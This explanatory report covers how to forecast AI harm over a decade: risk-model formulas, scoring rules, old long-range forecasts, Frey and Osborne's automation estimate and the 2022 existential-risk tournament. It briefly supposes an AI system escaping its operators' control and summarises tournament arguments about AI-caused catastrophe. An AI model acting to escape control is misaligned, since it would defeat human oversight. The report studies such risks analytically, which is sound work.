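# Forecasting the Harm AI Could Do Over Ten Years, and Making Law Under That Uncertainty

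## What a ten-year forecast of AI harm has to estimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when people misuse it, for example to break into computer networks or plan an attack with a biological weapon. It can also do harm when it malfunctions or acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Forecasters try to estimate how likely such events are over a given period and how much damage they would do. The field is young. The European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 both call on developers of the most capable systems to assess large-scale risks. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that these laws leave the method largely undefined and that specialists have not agreed on one.

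An AI law passed in 2026 may still apply in the mid-2030s. Legislators voting on it would like to know how much harm AI could do by then, and whether that justifies a strict law now, a light one or none. They cannot look up the expected harm in a table of past losses, as an insurer can for house fires, because the systems of the mid-2030s do not exist yet and the harms that worry people most have never occurred.

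### From capability to harm

Most measurement of AI covers capability, meaning what a system can do in a test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. It defines risk as safety engineers do, by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. A system that can write a working computer virus adds far more risk if every criminal gang can use it than if only its developer can.

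A forecaster of AI harm has to estimate what systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, how often misuse or malfunction will result, how well defences will work, and how governments and companies will react.

An AI capability can exist for decades before it is widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when products include it, and when society feels the effects. Language models mostly drafted the report, which was published by the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. American manufacturing as a whole showed productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist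 who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Some harms hardly depend on wide use, since one group with access to a dangerous system may be enough to cause them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the rate of misuse into the number of people or groups who would attempt an attack and the number of attempts each would make in a year. AI can increase the number of attackers by making attacks easier, and the number of attempts by automating them. Forecasters have to estimate malfunction separately, and they have no record from before AI to compare with a system that escapes its operators' control.

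Defences are hard to forecast because attackers and defenders both learn, and both have AI. An attacker whose first 100 fraudulent emails fail will use those failures to design the next one. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model which treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually works. A forecast also has to estimate how quickly developers and lawmakers will react. A developer may withdraw a system within a day of the first incident, while a parliament may need three years to pass a law.

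Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, write the chain in a very short form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

Murray and colleagues also include the amount of harm. They multiply how often someone sets off a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the resulting damage. Neither formula has a separate term for how governments respond over the years. This omission matters little over the 12 months that Murray and colleagues consider, but it matters a great deal over ten years.

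### How errors combine

Because the terms are multiplied together, errors in them compound. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each of which succeeds one time in five without AI. The attack as a whole then succeeds about 3 times in 10,000. If AI doubles the success rate of every step, the attack succeeds about once in 100 attempts. A forecaster who missed that doubling would underestimate the attack's success rate by a factor of 32.

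Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. If the forecaster is as likely to be too high as too low by a factor of two at each step, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is nearer to a factor of five. But errors about AI can easily share a cause. Someone who underrates future systems will underrate them at every step, and will probably also expect too few people to try the attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although one would expect more people to attempt an attack that works more often.

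Engineers have multiplied probabilities in this way for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues explain that the technique transfers poorly to AI because it assumes the analyst can list in advance the ways a system can fail, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose system used in open-ended settings. Murray and colleagues mostly model kinds of attack that have happened before, on the ground that wholly new kinds will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next year. That is a fair reason to leave new kinds out of a one-year forecast, but it does not justify leaving them out of a ten-year one.

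### Forecasts that change the outcome

People, unlike storms, respond to forecasts about themselves. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would alter the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to it and fill it up.

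Forecasts of AI harm can be self-defeating in the same way. If a credible warning of a serious attack leads companies to restrict their systems and a parliament to pay for defences, the attack may never come, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues note, and so may speed up that progress.

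Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, however. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose the risk of an attack is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by half a point. A published forecast of 20% would then be wrong, because it would lower the risk to 10%, but a forecast of about 13% would come true, because the risk would fall to about 13%.

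Legislation is a harder case because a bill either passes or fails. Suppose parliament acts only if the forecast exceeds 10%, and its law would cut the risk from 20% to 2%. Publishing a forecast above 10% then lowers the risk to 2%, while publishing any other forecast leaves it at 20%, so no published forecast can be correct.

A partial remedy is the conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens, such as the failure of the bill. The legislator needs two of them, one assuming the bill passes and one assuming it fails, because the difference between them is the estimated effect of her vote. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this kind because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a particular action would change it. But nobody can test both forecasts, because if the bill passes, what would have happened without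 it remains unknown.

### Forecasts that someone can check

A forecast's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a test for them. A clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2036?" fails this test because it doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count, or how large a part AI must play if an attacker used a chatbot alongside a textbook and a skilled friend. Sarma and colleagues observe a drawback of precise criteria on public forecasting platforms. A question about human-level AI has to be narrow enough to settle, and the narrower target is usually easier to reach than what people had in mind.

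The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. (METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a different "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks a system can complete.) As the forecast horizon grows, accuracy tends to fall and forecasters wait longer to learn whether they were right, which makes it hard to know whom to trust. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on questions with short horizons. AI researchers know the technology better, but most have no forecasting record. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI.

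Forecasters must also choose whether to report expected harm, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, or the probability that harm exceeds a stated threshold. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost a country $10 billion over a decade, while AI-assisted sabotage of the power grid has a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion and otherwise costs nothing. Both have an expected harm of $10 billion, but the chance of losing more than $100 billion is zero for the fraud and 1% for the sabotage.

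A government needs the expected figure to budget for compensation, and it needs the probability of crossing the threshold if it fears a loss it could not recover from. Aviation regulators already limit the probability of rare disasters. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI forecasters are far from that precise, and their methods are weakest for extreme losses. Murray and colleagues say their own method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme outcomes could account for much of the damage.

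### How a yearly risk adds up

Forecasters often state a risk per year, while the legislator cares about the decade. Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at least once within a period. If the yearly risk is a constant f, and one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through a single year without the event is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, so:

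cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of nuclear war, where a 1% chance each year compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century. Adding the yearly figures would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

When the risk changes from year to year, the same reasoning gives:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_T)

Here f₁ is the risk in the first year, f₂ the risk in the second year if the event has not yet happened, and so on. The table illustrates the formula with an invented danger whose risk starts at 0.1% a year. The numbers are not estimates of any real risk.

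| How the yearly risk develops | Risk in year 10 alone | Cumulative risk, 5 years | Cumulative risk, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Doubles every two years | 2.3% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Doubles every year until year 5, then stays level | 1.6% | 3% | 11% |
| Doubles every year | 51.2% | 3% | 72% |

All four rows start with the same risk today. The risk over ten years ranges from about 1% to about 72%, entirely because the rows assume different rates of growth. An error in the starting figure matters far less. If the annual risk stays constant, doubling it from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the ten-year risk from about 1% to about 2%.

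Growth is also the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on every link in the chain. Capability might double each year while better defences keep the risk level, or a small gain in capability might remove the last obstacle to an attack and make the risk jump. The annual probability cannot double indefinitely, since it would pass 100% in year 11, and the table shows how much the ten-year risk depends on when growth slows. Five years without an event is the most likely result under every row, so a quiet start would hardly help anyone tell a 1% chance of an event over the decade from a 72% chance.

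People draw opposite policy conclusions from this uncertainty. Some want governments to act before the harm appears, because proof may come too late and because trained staff and testing laboratories remain valuable even if the danger is slow to come. Others would wait for evidence, because rules written for systems that nobody has seen can immediately burden small firms, favour large ones and discourage useful research.

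## Ten-year forecasts whose dates have passed

Ten-year forecasts can't be scored until ten years have passed, so the evidence comes from people who wrote down their expectations decades ago and the few researchers who went back to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent some thirty years scoring expert judgment when he and Dan Gardner published *Superforecasting* in 2015. They saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Tetlock and colleagues have since found some evidence that people can, though on questions they had picked to be forecastable.

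### Nuclear weapons and national borders

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people nearly the same question, and also whether particular borders would move or particular regions would break away. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

Four of the 13 forecasters and 11 of the 34 classified themselves as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 34 classified themselves as specialists in borders and secession. The 1997 questionnaire instructions, however, limited this to people who had written on the subject. The remaining forecasters were highly educated generalists.

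Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is:

score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. That score is easy to beat when most countries never change, so the researchers added a harder comparison, a hypothetical forecaster who knows in advance what share of the cases will change, but not which ones, and gives that share as the probability every time.

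| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: imaginary forecaster | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: imaginary forecaster | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Ten years ahead, the proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 62% to the countries that did go nuclear and 4% to those that did not. The generalists gave 44% and 6%. The specialists were not just more alarmed than the generalists, because when they put a country above 50% they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

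Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes at any horizon, and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as it did for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that nuclear engineering specifies fairly exactly what a country needs to build a bomb, while political science has no comparable account of what makes borders change.

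These results are encouraging, but they are based on little evidence. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in the period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues list these faults, along with the small samples and the crude test of expertise, and say the study is a reason to do better ones. The answer scale is a particular problem for learning about rare disasters, because forecasters had to write zero for both a 4% risk and a 0.04% one.

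The choice of questions matters even more. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so they looked for things that change slowly and for reasons people partly understand. They accepted a variable only if between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Some questions, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, are too hard, while others, such as whether Iceland will become a nuclear power, need no expertise. Nuclear proliferation in general falls between those extremes. A forecaster in 1997 could draw on half a century of countries seeking the bomb and giving it up, and the list of countries suspected of seeking it had hardly changed since 1988.

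AI fails this test both because the technology changes within months and because the worst harms have no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster where the rate of events is unstable. They suspect that their best forecasters would lose the most accuracy, because those forecasters came closest to assuming a constant yearly risk.

One possible event in Tetlock and colleagues' data, nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, resembles an AI catastrophe because it has no precedent of the relevant kind. The proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. No such attack came, so the specialists got the better score. The specialists would have got the worse score if one had come in the first ten years, and nobody can say which group judged the risk better.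 Tetlock and colleagues note that the true risk might have been 5% a year and the world lucky, or it might have been a billion times smaller.

For disasters they recommend the logarithmic score instead, because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a low probability to something that then happens. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are about 2.3 and 4.6, so the second forecaster does twice as badly. A government choosing which forecasters to listen to about catastrophic risk should therefore check which rule was used to rank them.

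### What a larger collection of old forecasts can tell us

Forty-seven forecasters and two subjects are a small sample, and an obvious remedy is to collect many more old forecasts and count how often they came true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes how Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at that grant-making organisation, tried this and found it hard to learn much.

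Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. Depending on how strictly that description is read, it might include a chess computer or exclude everything built before 2020. Another from the same year was that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how often they had to be right.

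Forecasters also tended to leave out probabilities, or to use words like "likely" that readers interpret very differently. Muehlhauser recalls that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Without numbers, nobody can tell a forecaster who was confidently wrong from one who gave a sensible 30% to something that didn't happen.

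Muehlhauser then commissioned a systematic count. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. She judged 761 of them specific enough to assess, but she and her colleagues could determine the outcomes of only 435. They counted 152 of those, about 35%, as successes.

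Mullins treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen and allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon, so this result does not mean that a third of long-range forecasts come true. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This rule produced some odd results. In 1978 somebody predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss, but the forecast failed because the figure had already passed 55% in 1985.

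The same rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still count as a success, and a 25-year forecast can be seven and a half years out. Mullins found almost the same success rate at every horizon (34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years), but the errors could still have grown steadily with the horizon.

Mullins also compared methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. This is weak evidence against asking experts, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. It is also one reason to follow Open Philanthropy's advice against drawing major conclusions from the dataset.

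Some weaker conclusions still hold. Population forecasts succeeded more than twice as often as economic ones (41% against 18%), which fits the idea that slow-moving quantities are easier to predict, since the people who will be adults in ten years have already been born. Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts he examined on computers and communications proved correct, compared with less than about half in every other field of technology. He attributed the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967.

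This counts in favour of forecasting AI capability, which also depends on the price of computation, but it helps much less with forecasting harm. Someone who correctly predicted in 1967 that every home would have a cheap computer would still have had to predict computer crime, and then how well banks and police would cope with it.

Muehlhauser's complaints imply that, to be useful later, a forecast needs precise wording, a probability, a simple method to compare it with, and somebody committed to checking it. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had ever gone back to score them.

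### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

The best-known forecast of harm from AI that is now at least ten years old is about jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment* in September 2013. *The Future of Employment* estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk from "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Newspapers and governments repeated the number for years, often without explaining the method behind it.

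Frey and Osborne identified three remaining bottlenecks to automation: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and social tasks such as negotiation, persuasion and care. They argued that it was already largely possible to automate almost any other task, given enough data.

They then took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what different jobs involve. Working with machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, they labelled by hand the 70 they felt surest about as either fully automatable or not. They represented the bottlenecks with nine O*NET variables, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.

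Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, to relate the nine variables to the 70 labels. They then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They called occupations above 70% high risk, and these accounted for 47% of US employment.

The 47% figure is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 70%, so it includes every job in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. It isn't the share of jobs that would disappear, or the average job's chance of disappearing. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier on labels they had held back, and it predicted them well, but this test measures agreement with the people in the workshop. If those people were wrong about what machines would soon do, the classifier would extend their mistake to the other 632 occupations.

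Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, because that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Elsewhere they were less guarded, arguing that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated" and that persuading would not.

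Later accounts dropped the qualifications. *Behind the headline number*, a working paper critical of the original method, gives the claim as 47% of jobs at high risk "in the next 10 to 20 years", which treats a loose remark about timing as a deadline. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, say that 47% of US jobs are "at risk of automation" and give no date. A reader could therefore take the same number as a forecast that can be tested by 2033 or as one that can never be proved wrong.

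### How the critics and the experts disagreed

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. For example, the Oxford list gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but most bookkeepers in an international survey of adult skills said their work involved dealing with people face to face or in groups, which was hard to automate.

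Arntz and colleagues used that survey to see which tasks individual workers did. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a separate risk for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a risk above the 70% threshold, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9%.

Arntz and colleagues arrived at 9% rather than 47% because they made a different assumption about how tasks are combined into jobs. They started from the Oxford probabilities, so their estimate relied on the same judgments about the technology, made at the 2013 workshop. Neither team was estimating how many people would be out of work.

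*Behind the headline number* tested more directly whether the Oxford probabilities helped to explain which US occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018. It concluded that the probabilities added nothing to an older and simpler measure of how much routine work an occupation involves. Five years is a short trial for a claim about one or two decades, but a useful ranking should have begun to show some value in that time.

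The Pew Research Center asked about harm more directly. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith and Anderson, 2014) reports whether 1,896 experts thought AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these experts, 48% expected a net loss of jobs and 52% did not. Pew invited some respondents and let others join, so they were not a representative sample of any profession. They answered yes or no without giving a probability.

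Nobody can strictly settle the Pew question, even though it had a date, because nobody can count the jobs that AI created or prevented. But the pessimistic answer is hard to defend, since US payrolls grew by more than 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2025, and unemployment fell from over 7% to under 5%. If we treat the panel's 48% as a probability and the answer as no, its Brier score is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

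### Young workers in exposed jobs

The totals could hide damage to particular groups. AI systems that write fluent text and working code also became widely available only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since that release with how fast it changed in earlier periods, including the spread of the internet. It found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but this had begun before ChatGPT's release.

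Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied a narrower group, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow workers by age and occupation. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In the August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the gap for young workers had reached 19%.

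How much of this gap AI caused is still debatable. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms stopped the heavy hiring they had done during the pandemic. Both changes would have hurt young programmers. Controlling for shocks to whole firms removes part of this problem, but a firm short of money might still cut junior technical jobs first. A relative decline can also come from slow growth in exposed jobs rather than from layoffs. Still, the gap kept widening for another year, which is harder to explain by a hiring slump that began in 2022.

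### Three places where a jobs forecast can fail

A forecast of job losses can be wrong about what machines will be able to do, how quickly employers will use them, or how the labour market will respond. The evidence since 2013 includes examples of each kind of error.

Frey and Osborne underestimated what machines would do with language. As evidence that computers failed at even simplified social tasks, they cited the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. That evidence was out of date by 2025, when Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took one AI system, GPT-4.5, for the human in 73% of short conversations when it was told to adopt a persona.

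Forecasters have also underestimated what computers could do. Frey and Osborne quote two economists who in 2004 thought it hard to imagine a program that could turn left across oncoming traffic. Google announced self-driving cars in 2010. That success seems to have encouraged the belief that truck driving would "soon" follow, and Frey and Osborne's classifier gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in 2013 and about 2 million in 2023.

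Part of the delay was technical, but a truck that can drive itself on a test route still has to satisfy insurers, regulators and customers, and cost less than a driver. Forecasters who overlook these requirements expect adoption too soon. Adoption can also come sooner than forecast, because an employer may redesign the work until a limited machine can do it. Frey and Osborne describe how the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems avoided the hard problem of machine vision by sticking bar codes on the floor. A forecaster who assumed that automated warehouses needed robots that see as well as people would have predicted them too late.

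The labour market's response is the hardest of the three to predict. When software takes over some of a worker's tasks, she may spend the time on others, as Frey and Osborne noted. Her employer may charge less and sell more, or it may keep her and hire fewer graduates. That last response would fit the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, and it would barely change the unemployment rate.

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that even software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, but their classifier gave applications developers only about a 4% probability of being computerised. This was among the lowest on the list, because the job scored high on skills they considered hard to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. A government that had used the 2013 ranking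 to decide whom to retrain would have started with truck drivers and bookkeepers, and might well have retrained some of them as programmers.

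## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its first scores

Frey and Osborne gave no firm date and Pew's experts gave no probabilities, so nobody could score either forecast properly. In 2022 Tetlock's research team and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts included both dates and probabilities. It lasted from June to October, ending just before ChatGPT appeared. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or threats to human survival in general.

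The organisers wrote 172 questions. Their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed forecast horizons of under three years, ten years and more than 30 years. They hoped to learn whether people who did well on the short-term questions held a particular view about the long-term ones.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's arguments.

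Prizes for accuracy work when a question resolves in two years, but they can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to receive one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run outcomes that are good substitutes for long-run ones. The organisers therefore rewarded accuracy on the early questions, gave prizes for persuasive arguments, and used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030.

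Under reciprocal scoring, a participant also predicts what the other participants will say. Someone who puts a risk at 5% might expect the typical superforecaster to say 0.5% and the typical expert to say 4%. Her score depends on how close those two predictions are to what each group actually says.

People who scored well on this measure tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Their scores may not be a good reason to trust those estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

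### What the two groups thought of AI

According to Scott Alexander's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. A catastrophe today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Black Death would probably not count as one, because its deaths were spread over decades.

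The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%. The median AI expert put extinction at 3%. Accounts differ on the experts' figure for catastrophe. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes *The Economist* as giving 12%, while the Forecasting Research Institute described the experts' figure as around four times the superforecasters', which would be nearer 9%.

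The forecasts for 2030 are more useful than those for 2100 when writing a law that may last into the mid-2030s. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. If the yearly risk were constant, their 2.13% estimate for the century would imply about a 0.2% chance by the end of 2030. Their actual figure was about twenty times lower, so they evidently expected the danger to grow. A government that accepts their estimate for the century could still face a much larger risk this decade if they were wrong about the timing.

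Participants with low estimates argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI system to kill people on every remote island and in every forest, and that governments would not let AI control critical systems. Those with higher estimates replied that people would hand over control because doing so would be more efficient, and that very capable AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes.

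Expectations about when such AI would arrive explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked for conditional forecasts that assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. Still, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same technology.

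### Why months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their views when the outcome was too far off for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As support, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

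Some participants had simpler explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Another participant recalled that replies to his written arguments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

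Better discussion might have helped, but new evidence did little. When the institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, most kept their original answers.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a threat to human survival. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore not a reliable measure of what AI researchers as a whole think.

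Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease as well. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differences in how dangerous people think the world is.

The form of a question can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had firmer views, but the tournament had included no test of this. Estimates such as 0.38% and 3% are small enough for the effect to matter.

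### How the early forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and gave the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the resolved questions were about AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

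| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One low forecast for an event that then happened proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same general advance in language models raised all four scores. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large underestimate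 of AI progress, and that the superforecasters' was larger.

Superforecasters also underestimated how much developers would spend. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected such spending to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, whereas the research group Epoch assumed 34% to 91%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reported that the price of computation was also already outside the range that participants had considered 90% likely.

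Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a prize contest on AI benchmarks. The best system then solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual figure was 50%, a level they had expected around 2025. However, progress was slower than they forecast on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate tampering. That result would also matter to a regulator worried about unreliable systems. The contest therefore does not support a rule that AI always moves faster than people expect.

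The tournament's climate questions are stronger evidence against such a rule. Both groups expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to become cheap quickly. The median forecasts for 2024 were $4.50 per kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from climate experts, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000. The machines captured 10,000.

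The specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were nearly identical. The fields may have differed partly because a developer can release a better language model to everyone at once, while a cheaper way to make hydrogen requires new factories. Some harms from AI will also depend on slow physical work, so a forecaster who has learned from the benchmark results to expect fast progress could easily expect those harms too soon.

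### Shifting dates in surveys of AI researchers

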